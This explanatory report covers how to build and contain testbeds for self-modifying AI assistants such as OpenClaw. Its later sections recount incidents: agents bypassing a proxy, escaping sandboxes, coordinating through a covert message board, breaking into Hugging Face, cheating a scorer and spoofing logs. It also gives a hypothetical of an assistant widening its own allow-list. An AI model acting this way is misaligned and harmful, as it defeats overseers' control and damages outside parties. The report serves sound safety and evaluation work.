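# Sandboxed testbeds for self-modifying AI assistants

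## What is a self-modifying assistant, and why does it need its own kind of test?

A self-modifying assistant is an AI assistant whose actions change the stored material or code that shapes its later behaviour. It may write a note to read later, revise its standing instructions, add a program to its tools or edit the software that runs it. Many papers call this a "self-evolving agent". Researchers study such assistants in sandboxed testbeds, which are isolated computing environments where the assistant can modify itself while doing realistic jobs, without affecting anyone's real mail or money.

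The most familiar example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that first appeared in November 2025. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 360,000 people had starred its code on the software-sharing site GitHub by May 2026. The owner installs OpenClaw on their own computer, connects it to a language model such as Claude or Gemini, and talks to it through a messaging app such as Telegram. It can read and write files, run commands, send email and, if the owner connects a payment service, issue refunds.

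### An assistant made of files

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, using billions of numerical weights fixed during training. It does nothing else and keeps nothing between sessions. The program around the model, called the harness, turns it into an assistant. When a message arrives, the harness combines it with the relevant stored files and sends the text to the model. If the model's reply requests a tool, such as a command that moves a document, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit on steps. OpenClaw is one such harness. Testing an assistant therefore always means testing a harness and a model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

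The model starts each session blank, so anything the assistant has learned must be stored. OpenClaw's default instructions tell the model that it is a fresh instance each session and that its files provide continuity. The project's documentation page *Agent workspace* lists these files. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md holds persona and boundaries, and USER.md holds the owner's stable preferences; the harness loads all three at every session. MEMORY.md holds facts and decisions worth keeping, and loads only in the owner's private sessions. A memory folder holds daily logs, and a skills folder holds written procedures for particular jobs.

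These are mostly ordinary text files. The owner can edit them, and so can the assistant, with the same tools it uses on any other document. The assistant also edits them without being asked, and the changes take effect at once. OpenClaw's *Self-learning* explains that self-learning is on by default. The assistant patches a learned skill that misled it, saves a new procedure after difficult work, and reviews past conversations in the background for anything it missed.

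*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu et al., 2026) divides this stored material into three parts by function. Capability is what the assistant can do, and covers the skills folder with its scripts and their descriptions. Identity is who the assistant is and how it behaves, and includes the persona, the owner's profile and the operating rules. Knowledge is what the assistant has learned, stored in MEMORY.md. The paper uses this division to study how an attacker might plant harmful content in each part, but it is also useful for testing because the parts affect the assistant in different ways. Identity and knowledge files work only through the text the model reads. A capability file may contain code that runs directly on the computer without the model ever inspecting it, so a tester who checks only the text the model reads could miss what changed.

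The categories of identity, knowledge and capability overlap. If the owner wants invoices filed under the supplier's name, the assistant could record that as a preference in USER.md, a rule in AGENTS.md, a fact in MEMORY.md or a procedure in a skill, and the category would depend on where it was stored. OpenClaw's command for learning on request reduces the ambiguity by sending procedures to skills and facts and preferences to memory, but many lessons are partly procedure and partly fact or preference.

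### What an assistant can change

The threefold division covers the files that OpenClaw rewrites most readily. It leaves out the settings, the harness's own code and the model. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, draw the main line between a model's weights and everything around them (prompts, memory, tools and control logic), and observe that changes of the latter kind are typically faster to make and easier to reverse. A finer ordering, from the easiest to undo to the hardest, is a matter of judgement, but it runs roughly like this:

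1. Memory notes. Deleting a line from MEMORY.md removes it, unless the assistant has meanwhile copied its content into another note.
2. Instructions. An owner who keeps the workspace under version control, which OpenClaw recommends, can restore the earlier text of AGENTS.md or SOUL.md. An instruction bears on every session, though, and may have coloured many other notes before anyone withdraws it.
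3. Skills and tools. A skill is a written description of how to do a job, and it may bring programs of its own. OpenClaw can undo the changes that its self-learning makes. Removing a skill does not reverse whatever its programs did elsewhere on the machine.
4. Configuration. These are the settings that determine, for example, which model the harness calls and whether it confines its tools. A study that Duke University's *the claw has matured* (2026) quotes puts configuration beside skills and memory among the things personal assistants now modify for themselves. OpenClaw stores its settings outside the workspace, so a backup of the workspace alone will not bring them back.
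5. Harness code. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Peter Steinberger, who created the program, describes an agent that knows its own source code and modifies its own software. Reinstalling an old version is possible. But a faulty edit can disable the very program that would have made the repair, and old code may not read data that newer code has stored in a different format.
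6. Model weights. Here the assistant's experience becomes training data for the model itself. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, note that nobody can precisely roll back such a change, in contrast to an edit of text. A full copy of the old weights does restore the old model, but it discards everything learned since; there is no single line to delete.

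OpenClaw's file-based learning does not include the last item, changing weights, so evidence about that has to come from other systems. The order also covers only changes to the assistant, not their effects elsewhere. For example, deleting a bad rule does not recall the emails the assistant sent while following it.

Authors disagree about whether the first item belongs on the list. Lin and colleagues set three conditions for a self-evolving agent: some signal of success or failure must guide its changes, the changes must outlast the session, and the agent must decide on them without a person approving each step. A system that only appends every conversation to a store fails the first condition, while one that writes criticisms of its own failed attempts and consults them later passes. Ren and colleagues include lasting updates to memory but exclude working material that disappears when a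 task ends. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants that write software, counts only changes that persistently alter how the agent solves later tasks, not those that just improve the current answer.

This report counts saving a memory as self-modification, whether or not it was guided, provided that the memory survives the session and the harness can retrieve it. The condition about guidance is reasonable, since a growing archive is not much of a self-improvement, but it is awkward for a tester. An unguided note can change later behaviour as much as a carefully chosen one, and the test is supposed to find out whether a note helps, harms or does nothing. Because this usage is broad, results for one of the six kinds of self-modification do not automatically apply to the others. For example, an experiment with notes in a text file is poor evidence about retraining a model.

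Persistent state is everything in the assistant, of any of the six kinds, that survives from one task to the next. World state is everything outside the assistant that its actions can alter, such as mailboxes, databases and the owner's documents. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) represents the whole arrangement as (π, H, C, W), where π is the model, H is the harness, C is the lasting text that the harness can draw on, and W is the external state. During a task, the assistant's actions change W. Afterwards, a separate update step may revise π, H or C based on what happened and how well it went.

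In OpenClaw, the two kinds of state share a folder. The workspace that holds MEMORY.md is also the default working directory, so a report that the owner requested can sit beside the assistant's notes to itself. Emptying the workspace to reset "the world" therefore also erases the assistant's memory. Copying the workspace saves only part of "the assistant", because some of the persistent state is stored elsewhere, including the settings, some installed skills and the index that the harness uses to search memory.

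### A rule for filing invoices

Suppose a small firm gives its assistant a task, meaning a job with a defined starting point and a definite standard of success. The task is to file the twenty invoices in the mailbox. The assistant sorts them by the date they arrived. A verifier, here a short program that compares each invoice's location with a list the assistant cannot open, finds eleven in the right place. The owner explains that invoices belong under the supplier's name, ordered by the date printed on them. The assistant refiles the batch and adds a line to AGENTS.md: "File each invoice under its supplier, then by invoice date." A week later, the assistant files a second batch of twenty, and the verifier finds seventeen in the right place.

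Most benchmarks would miss the improvement because they restore the original files before every task. This erases the rule before the second batch, so the assistant goes back to sorting by arrival date and scores the same as if it had written nothing. They would also miss a bad rule. If the assistant had told itself to delete any invoice that looked like a duplicate, the reset would remove that instruction before it did any damage.

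Testers have good reason to reset the environment before each trial, or attempt at a task. Anthropic recommends doing so, and reports that in some internal tests its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by previous trials. Such leftovers contaminate tests of an ordinary assistant, but when the assistant modifies itself, some of them are what is being tested. In *PAST-Bench*, a benchmark for personal assistants, Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) object to one-off scores on fresh sessions because they measure whether an assistant can do today's task, leaving open whether it becomes better at serving the same person.

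Wiping nothing doesn't solve the problem either. The rule may have raised the score from eleven to seventeen, but the supplier folders from the first batch are still on the disk, so the assistant could have copied the pattern without reading its rule. The owner's correction might also still be in the running conversation, in which case the model had it as input anyway. The second batch may have been easier, or the company that supplies the model could have updated it during the week. A model's output also varies from run to run, so some of the six extra invoices may be luck. Xue and colleagues list much the same rival explanations for real assistants, including the underlying model, the prompt, the difficulty of the tasks and noise in the scoring.

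In a better test, the tester takes a snapshot, a saved copy of the assistant and its surroundings, just after the first batch. The tester makes two copies of the snapshot and deletes the rule from one. Each copy then starts a new conversation and receives the same second batch, and the same verifier checks the results. The tester repeats this several times. If the copy with the rule files about seventeen invoices correctly and the copy without it files about sixteen, most of the result came from the folders. If the copy without the rule files only eleven correctly, that would suggest the rule made the difference.

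Xue and colleagues build their benchmark around this kind of comparison. They run each later task with and without access to what earlier tasks left behind, keeping the prompt, grader, tools and random seed the same. They call this a strong control but don't claim that it proves cause. Their switch is coarser than the one in the example because it removes saved documents, memories and skills together. With the invoices, a tester could learn whether anything retained had helped, but not whether the rule had. Chen and colleagues instead use three conditions (Reset, Frozen and Evolving) to separate keeping state from updating it.

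### Four demands on a testbed

A testbed for such an assistant has to meet four demands, the first of which is containment. OpenClaw's workspace is a default location, not a barrier, so the assistant's tools can reach other parts of the machine unless the owner turns on sandboxing. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, that limits what the assistant can reach. A self-modifying assistant must not be able to edit those limits, and the settings and code that it can change may include the ones that confine it.

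The second demand is a known starting state. The tester has to know exactly which notes, rules, skills, settings and code the assistant begins with, and be able to recreate them. The tester should also record the version of the harness. OpenClaw 2.0, released in late August 2026, reworked nearly everything, including memory and skills, so results from that spring apply to a noticeably different program.

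Third, the test needs realistic work. A rule about invoices can only help if more invoices arrive, and it is only seriously tested if some of them are awkward or the owner changes the system halfway through the year. A set of unrelated puzzles gives an assistant little reason to learn anything and few chances to use what it learned.

The last requirement is a fair comparison, in which the assistant with its changes and the assistant without them face the same tasks, with the same model and the same limits on time and computing. This is hard to reconcile with the third requirement, because two copies of an assistant will end up facing different tasks over a month of realistic work. For example, if one copy files an invoice badly and the owner complains, that copy has to deal with the complaint and the other doesn't.

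## Which parts of a testbed are shared, and which are built for each domain?

A domain is a kind of work with its own data, tools and standard of success, such as filing invoices, arranging meetings or repairing software. If the firm in the invoice example also wants to test its assistant on the office calendar, it can reuse the sandbox, the connection to the language model and the record-keeping. It must build a calendar, fill it with appointments and write a verifier to tell good schedules from bad ones. The assistant's persistent state, such as its notes and skills, could be shared between the two domains or kept separate for each.

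### The parts, in the order a trial uses them

Many recent benchmarks run on Harbor, an open-source program that its developers first wrote for Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line. A Harbor task is a package containing an instruction, an environment, tests and a reference solution. According to *COMPOSITE-Stem* (2026), a benchmark built on Harbor, the program creates a sandbox for each trial, runs the agent's loop inside it, and then runs the verifier, which writes out a score and logs. A testbed for self-modifying assistants needs a few more parts. This is roughly the order in which they come into play:

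| Part | What it does in a trial | Usually |
|---|---|---|
| Task runner | Reads the task, starts the trial and collects the results | Shared |
| Base image | Supplies the operating system and common programs inside the sandbox | Shared |
| Seed data | Fills the mailbox, calendar or folders that the assistant will find | Built per domain |
| Mock services | Imitate outside services such as email, with known starting data | Built per domain |
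| State store | Holds the assistant's notes, skills and settings between tasks and loads them at the start | Shared |
| Adapter | Installs the assistant, passes it the instruction and connects it to the tools | Shared, one per assistant |
| Model access | Sends text to the language model and returns its replies | Shared |
| Budget meter | Counts time, text and money, and stops a trial that exceeds its limit | Shared |
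| Tools | Let the assistant act on this kind of work | Built per domain |
| Simulated user | Answers the assistant's questions and corrects its mistakes | Built per domain |
| Rules | Set out what the assistant may and may not do | Built per domain |
| Event log | Records each tool call and its result | Shared |
| Verifier | Checks whether the assistant did the task | Built per domain |

Ordinary benchmarks have no state store. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which tests agents on real command-line jobs, reports that Harbor starts a fresh container for every task. The assistant therefore loses its changes to itself unless the tester copies them into the next container.

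Some components are partly shared and partly built for each domain. The simulated user needs a separate script for each domain, but the same language model can play the user in every domain. The budget meter can be the same program everywhere, but its limits need to vary because a sensible time limit for answering an email would be far too short for repairing software.

### What a common interface gains, and what it distorts

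The most obvious benefit of a shared interface is that it saves labour. Connecting m benchmarks to n agents takes m × n pieces of work if every benchmark has its own interface, but only m + n if they share one, because each benchmark and each agent then needs a single adapter. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Harbor now supports 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks, so about 100 adapters replace some 1,760 separate connections.

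Sharing parts of a testbed also makes results comparable. Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with each model in two harnesses and three trials per setting, at a cost of more than $300,000. Because the tasks and scoring stayed the same, they could separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. The gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times as wide as the gap between the best and worst harnesses. None of these agents carried anything over from one task to the next, but the result suggests that changing the model partway through a self-modification study could easily obscure the effect of a new skill or rule.

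An adapter can also alter the test it is meant to carry over. To guard against this, Shi and colleagues ran the same agent and model on the original and adapted versions of each benchmark and compared the scores. Human reviewers in their later audit still found a serious fault in the adapter for GAIA2, a benchmark in which events occur while the agent works. On all four GAIA2 tasks that reached the reviewers, the adapter never triggered the simulated events that the verifier was waiting for, so every trial timed out whatever the agent did. An ordinary agent would only get wrong scores on those four tasks, but a self-modifying assistant might also record a lesson from the failure and apply it to tasks that worked properly.

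A shared runner may suit some assistants better than others. *TerminalWorld* found that agents from outside developers sometimes failed to install on older or unusual base images, whereas Harbor's own agent, Terminus-2, needs only a working command line. Counting those failures as wrong answers would favor Terminus-2. But its lack of built-in tools for images or the web puts it at a disadvantage. When Shi and colleagues matched trials by task, 42% of those with Terminus-2 ran out of time, compared with 26% of those with the other harnesses.

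Self-modification adds a risk that neither study examined. A runner that shuts down the container as soon as it receives an answer could cut short OpenClaw's background review of its conversations, and the tester would conclude that the assistant had learned nothing.

### ClawsBench: building the parts for office work

In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built the domain-specific parts for office work by writing mock versions of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and the messaging service Slack. Each mock is a separate program with its own small database, and it accepts the same requests as the real service. They recorded requests and replies from real accounts and compared the mocks' replies with them, which exposed 11 recurring kinds of bug. They save a snapshot of the databases before each task so that every trial can start from the same mailbox and files. Afterwards,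 the verifier inspects the databases to see what changed, so an assistant gets no credit for an email it only claims to have sent.

The benchmark has 44 tasks. Twenty are ordinary jobs scored from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.8 or more counts as success. The other 24 contain a trap, such as confidential figures that the assistant should not forward or a planted instruction inside a document. Their scores range from −1 to 1, and anything below zero counts as an unsafe action. Doing nothing scores zero, so an assistant that never acts records no unsafe actions.

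Li and colleagues also varied two kinds of text separately. Domain skills are files that explain the commands for each service. The routing prompt, which they call a meta prompt, contains ten general rules for working across services, five about safety and five about getting the work done. A self-modifying assistant writes skills and standing instructions like these for itself, but in this experiment the researchers supplied both, and the assistants started every trial with the same versions. The experiment can therefore show how much good skills and instructions help, but not whether an assistant could write them.

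Six models and four harnesses (OpenClaw, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) made 11 pairings. To save money, the team tried all four combinations of skills and prompt on only five of the pairings, and mostly compared "neither" with "both" on the rest. That gave 33 conditions, with five attempts at each task and 7,224 usable trials. On OpenClaw, the only harness that ran all six models, the results were:

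| Model | Success, neither | Success, both | Unsafe actions, neither | Unsafe actions, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 63% | 0% | 23% |
| GLM-5 | 3% | 60% | 0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 58% | 4% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 56% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 53% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 39% | 0% | 23% |

Across all the harnesses, success with both kinds of text ranged from 39% to 64%, and unsafe actions from 7% to 33%.

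Much of the jump in success rate from almost nothing to more than half comes from telling the assistant how the tools work. Without the skill files, assistants made up commands, and between 39% and 65% of runs ended within three steps. With neither kind of text, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 30% of tasks in Codex, compared with 1% in OpenClaw, because Codex comes with its own tool descriptions. Once the assistants had both, switching harness changed the success rate by at most six percentage points.

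For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, either the skills or the prompt alone raised success to roughly 55–60%, and adding the other made little difference. But skills increased unsafe actions, while the prompt reduced them. Flash-Lite in Gemini CLI acted unsafely in 48% of safety trials with skills alone and in 33% with both. A testbed that recorded only that the assistant's text had changed would not show these opposing effects.

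These gains probably overstate what to expect on new work. The team wrote the ten rules after studying 1,200 trials on 40 of the benchmark's own tasks, and they describe the improvement as an upper bound until someone repeats the test on held-out tasks. The figures are also imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus's success rate is 42% to 82%, and the top five models are statistically indistinguishable.

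A small detail in a domain-specific part of the testbed also partly explains GPT-5.4's low rate of unsafe actions. The mock services displayed a notice that authentication was disabled. GPT-5.4 took this as a reason to stop in OpenClaw, where it refused to continue in 39 runs, but it carried on in Codex after seeing the same notice.

### Two ways to add a domain

One way to build a testbed is to write tasks by hand and package them for a shared runner. Ding, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 tasks for *WildClawBench*, ranging from negotiating a meeting time over several emails to cutting goal highlights from a football match. They first built their own system, with a separate base image for each of four harnesses. Later they repackaged every task for the shared runner Harbor as a folder containing a settings file, an instruction, an environment and tests. One command can now run any agent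 with a Harbor adapter on the whole set. To protect the verifier, the original system copies the answers and grading scripts into the container only after the agent has finished.

Separating the parts this way is difficult in practice. Model access is supposed to be a shared part, independent of the tasks, but some of the task prompts and grading scripts in *WildClawBench* refer by name to OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models. A tester who connects to a model another way has to edit those prompts and scripts.

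The harness made a large difference to some models on these tasks. MiMo V2 Pro scored 48.1% in Hermes Agent and 29.9% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.4 varied only between 48.4% and 56.8% across the four harnesses. The choice of pairings in the Harbor study helps explain why it found a small harness effect. Shi and colleagues ran each model either in its own maker's harness or in Terminus-2, so they never tested a model in a harness that another company had tuned for its own models.

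*WildClawBench* also lets an owner load a personal OpenClaw workspace before running the 60 tasks. The workspace acts as a rudimentary state store. Owners can use it to compare what two assistants have already learned, but each task has its own container, so the benchmark is not designed to show whether an assistant improves over the course of the run.

The second way is to have a language model generate the domain. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a plain-language request, such as one for ten email tasks of medium difficulty. A parser breaks the request into the actions, objects and constraints it mentions. A generator then writes an environment E = (P, M, C), where P is the task in words, M is the set of tools together with a log of every call, and C is a list of weighted checks. If no suitable mock service exists, the generator writes one and asks the user to confirm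 it. A validator then checks that the task includes everything in the request and is possible. The system retries a failed task up to three times and then discards it.

With this method the team produced 1,040 environments, using 15 mock services, in 18 hours and for about $80 in model fees. They estimate that writing 104 comparable tasks by hand takes 208 hours. Much of the saving comes from sharing parts that other testbeds build separately. The checks in C come from a fixed set of 15 types, so nobody has to program a new verifier for each task. Adapters come in three forms: a plugin for OpenClaw, a server that uses a common protocol for connecting tools, and a skill file with instructions for sending web requests. All three connect to the same mock services and produce the same log.

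Shared scoring can produce misleading results. ClawEnvKit calculates a score as safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness), where safety is 0 or 1 and robustness is the share of deliberately injected service errors from which the agent recovered. Every model and every harness averaged 100% on robustness, so that component did not distinguish between them and added roughly 20 points out of 100 to any run that broke no safety rule. With the model held constant, average scores ranged from 53.2 to 69.0 across nine harnesses, but these scores include the robustness points and so overstate how much of the work the agents finished.

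### One persistent state, or one for each domain?

Packaging and generation both produce separate tasks. To test learning, someone has to join the tasks into a stream and decide what the assistant carries from one to the next. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this with six existing benchmarks. It connects them through Exgentic, a framework that standardises communication between agents and benchmarks, whereas Harbor standardises the task package and the container.

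The experiments used 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks. AppWorld involves writing code to operate simulated apps, BFCL tests calls to software functions, and BrowseComp-Plus requires research in a fixed collection of documents. HLE contains expert academic questions, SWE-bench Verified has real software bugs to fix, and Tau2 uses customer-service conversations for a telecoms company. The agents never saw the correct answers, so they had to judge their own attempts from what happened during the task.

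Five methods controlled how the agents changed themselves:

- ACE builds up a playbook of strategies that the model reads with every task.
- A-Mem keeps linked notes and retrieves the relevant ones.
- ReasoningBank stores lessons from successes and failures.
- AutoSkill writes and revises reusable skills.
- "Harness" revises the system prompt, skills and memory together. Despite its name, it does not rewrite the harness's code.

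Yan and colleagues compared three ways of arranging the persistent state. In the Isolated arrangement, each benchmark has its own state, which starts empty. In Sequential, one state passes through all six benchmarks in a fixed order, from AppWorld to Tau2. In Interleaved, the 300 tasks are shuffled together and share one state. They ran each arrangement with three models and three shuffled task orders.

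They define the evolution gain as

Δ = Perf(M, Q, S) − Perf(M, Q, ∅)

where M is the model, Q is the task stream, S is the state that the assistant builds up, and ∅ means that the state stays empty throughout. A gain of +2 means that the assistant scored two percentage points higher with its accumulated state than the same model did without any. The baseline scores were 45.8% for GPT-5.4, 56.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. The average gains, in percentage points, were:

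| Averaged over | Isolated | Sequential | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | +1.37 | +0.75 | +0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.35 | −0.78 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +2.71 | +1.98 | +2.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.75 | +1.05 | +0.90 |
| ACE | +2.28 | +2.26 | −1.26 |
| Harness | +1.91 | −0.86 | +1.01 |
| A-Mem | +1.93 | +1.71 | +2.22 |
| ReasoningBank | +0.78 | +0.46 | +1.79 |
| AutoSkill | −0.07 | +0.19 | +0.72 |

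Yan and colleagues conclude that separate states are the most reliable choice. Of the 45 combinations of model, method and task order, 34 beat the baseline with separate states, compared with 28 in each of the other arrangements. But the arrangements' average scores differ by little more than half a point, and individual results vary widely. GPT-5.4 with A-Mem and a separate state scored 12%, 54% and 84% on Tau2 in the three task orders, an average of 50.0% with a standard deviation of 36.2 points. Claude Opus 4.7 with the Harness method scored 94% on Tau2 in one Sequential run and 42% in another.

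The design happens to include a check on how much of this is chance. AppWorld always comes first in the Sequential arrangement, so the assistant starts it with an empty state and meets the tasks in the same order as in the Isolated arrangement. The two scores should therefore differ only by random variation. Yet in one of the three task orders, Gemini with the Harness method scored 36.0% on AppWorld in Isolated and 43.0% in Sequential. The baseline also varies by chance, but the study does not measure by how much. Each model's baseline scores are identical in all three task orders, which suggests that the team ran the baseline once and reused the result. Three orders and one baseline seem too few to rank arrangements that are half a point apart.

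The differences between methods are larger, plausibly because ACE gives the model its whole playbook, including advice about repairing software when the task is to help a telecoms customer. ACE gained 2.28 points with separate states and lost 1.26 in the mixed stream. ReasoningBank and AutoSkill retrieve only the entries that seem relevant, and each did better in the mixed stream than with separate states in seven of nine comparisons. The size of the playbook may matter too. By the end of the mixed stream, ACE had accumulated 1,251 entries with Claude and 209 with Gemini, and moving from separate states to the mixed stream lowered the score by about five points with Claude and less than one with Gemini. With GPT-5.4, however, ACE accumulated 552 entries and the score fell by nearly five points, so the relationship is weak at best.

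If this explanation is right, an owner doesn't have to make the same choice for the whole assistant. OpenClaw's AGENTS.md resembles ACE's playbook, but the harness can also search stored notes for what a task needs. It might make sense to keep AGENTS.md short and general, and put domain-specific advice in skills and searchable notes. AgentStream did not test this combination.

A second conclusion, that weaker models fail to benefit from self-modification, needs more caution. GPT-5.4 ranks as the weakest model partly because its HLE baseline was 2%, or one correct answer in 50, while Gemini's was 52%. Without HLE, the gap between their average baselines shrinks from about 11 points to three. Exgentic has agents answer HLE questions through a series of tool calls instead of in a single reply, and GPT-5.4's low score could partly reflect trouble with that format. Yan and colleagues say their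 ranking of the models may not hold in other frameworks. Only A-Mem raised GPT-5.4's average, and it cost nearly six times as much per task as the baseline.

The six benchmarks also have little in common. Learning to repair a software library is unlikely to help with a question about a phone contract, so a shared state was more likely to cause confusion than to help. A personal assistant's domains overlap much more. The supplier whose invoices it files may also appear in the owner's calendar and email, and if each domain had a separate state, the owner would have to repeat any correction to the supplier's name in each one.

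## How is an assistant that can change itself kept inside the test?

The firm in the invoice example wants its assistant to act freely on a simulated mailbox and not at all on the real one. Mock services make this possible only while the assistant cannot reach the real ones. Testers therefore put several barriers around the assistant, so that a fault in one doesn't immediately let it out.

### Layers of isolation

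| Layer | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | What a program may ask the operating system to do, for example by denying it administrator rights | Anything an ordinary user of the machine can do |
| Container | Which files, programs and connections a program can see | Flaws in the core of the operating system, which containers on the same machine share |
| Virtual machine | Contact with the real computer, by giving the assistant a simulated one with its own operating system | Flaws in the software that runs the simulation |
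| Separate credentials | Which accounts the assistant can use | Anything those accounts have permission to do |
| Network allow-list | Which addresses the assistant can contact | Misuse of the addresses on the list |
| Resource limits | How much time, memory, storage and money a trial can use | Harm that costs little |
| Live monitoring | How long bad behaviour can go unnoticed | Behaviour that the monitor fails to recognise |
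| Stop switch | How long bad behaviour can continue once someone notices | Whatever has already happened outside the sandbox |

The first three layers protect the tester's computer but do little for anyone else. An assistant that can't escape its virtual machine can still send a harmful email if it has a mail account and a network connection. Protecting outsiders depends mostly on limiting the assistant's credentials and network access.

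Even virtual machines can fail. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that when OpenAI told its strongest models to try to break out of its research systems, some escaped their sandboxes by combining several bugs, and others exchanged messages between machines that OpenAI had isolated from each other. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone, and describes using restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and a network perimeter together.

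One way to handle credentials is never to give the assistant real ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran OpenClaw in a sandbox and supplied only dummy keys. A proxy, a program that relays requests, stood between the assistant and outside services. The setup was meant to hide who was running the test, but the assistant worked this out after bypassing the proxy and connecting to outside services directly. A proxy is a barrier only if the network blocks every other route. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), also recommends using short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke and testing the emergency shutdown before it is needed.

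### Limits that the assistant cannot edit

Suppose the invoice assistant's settings include a list of websites it may visit. A supplier moves its invoices to a new site, so the assistant adds that site to the list and downloads them. The owner might be pleased with the result, but the list didn't limit the assistant, because the assistant could change it at any time. A permission stored in a file that the assistant can edit only records a preference. For the permission to limit the assistant, a program outside the sandbox has to enforce a copy that the assistant cannot reach. The assistant can still be allowed to edit its own copy, so that the tester can learn from what it tries to add.

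Self-modification also affects where the harness should run. In AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025), a model's tool actions run inside the sandbox. A tester can safely keep a fixed harness outside it. But if the assistant can rewrite its harness, the harness has to go inside too, and the tester can no longer trust anything the harness reports. The network rules, budget meter, verifier, event log and saved snapshots must therefore stay outside the area the assistant can write to. The assistant may keep its own log, but the tester should rely on the one recorded by the mock services and the connection to the model, since they handle every request.

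A change the assistant makes in one trial may also have no visible effect until a later one. While processing the March invoices, the assistant might write a script that emails the supplier whenever an invoice doesn't match an order. If every March invoice matches, the script does nothing, and someone watching the trial sees nothing wrong. The first mismatch may come in June, when the tester has moved on to a trial with looser network rules. As well as watching behaviour, the tester should therefore compare the assistant's files before and after each trial, and treat everything a later trial loads as untrusted.

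The same delay weakens the stop switch. Ending the trial stops the running programs, but the script remains in the saved state and will return with the next snapshot. A proper stop also revokes the assistant's credentials and sets aside everything it saved since the last snapshot the tester checked.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. These agents were not personal assistants. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was running ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards off to measure the agents' full ability. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in its own sandbox, without internet access.

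The sandboxes did share one service, an internal package service that OpenAI provided so that agents could install software without going online. But the service itself was connected to the internet, and many agents used the same credentials for it, according to OpenAI's technical report. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other there, which required no exploit because the shared credentials let them write files. By late May, some agents had also exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet.

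OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On June 27 a security alert led responders to the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the package service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The next day, agents built a new message board by a different method and got back onto the internet through another flaw.

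Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, and the company connected the two events on July 20.

The agents were looking for help with their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between July 7 and 13, the period that OpenAI defined as in scope. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days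 trying to get the scorer to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. A tester who relied on such transcripts could easily be wrong about why an assistant had improved.

OpenAI had not given these agents a memory that lasted between tasks, but the package service became one. OpenAI found that the unauthorised communication often began when an agent left a note as external memory and other agents came across it. Clearing the message board in July did not restore the original conditions, because the agents that rebuilt it ran on a model that OpenAI had been training while the first board existed. Nobody has shown that the training taught the model to build message boards, but OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became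 more common over a training run that contributed to the model. If a study lets an assistant's weights change, resetting the sandbox may not remove the effects of earlier runs.

OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they were not running on these evaluations. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than catching a new incident would be, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. The June alert also shows that detection achieves little if nobody has to act on it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

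OpenAI also found that, on ExploitGym, using the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But a self-modifying assistant may be able to rewrite both the harness and the prompt. The Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and this warning matters even more when the assistant can edit the prompt.

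### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In the same month, agents at AISI took harmful actions on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted security challenges on two simulated networks. The agents worked inside virtual machines and none tried to break out, but AISI had left the internet open, partly so that agents could download tools and partly to match what a human attacker could do. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

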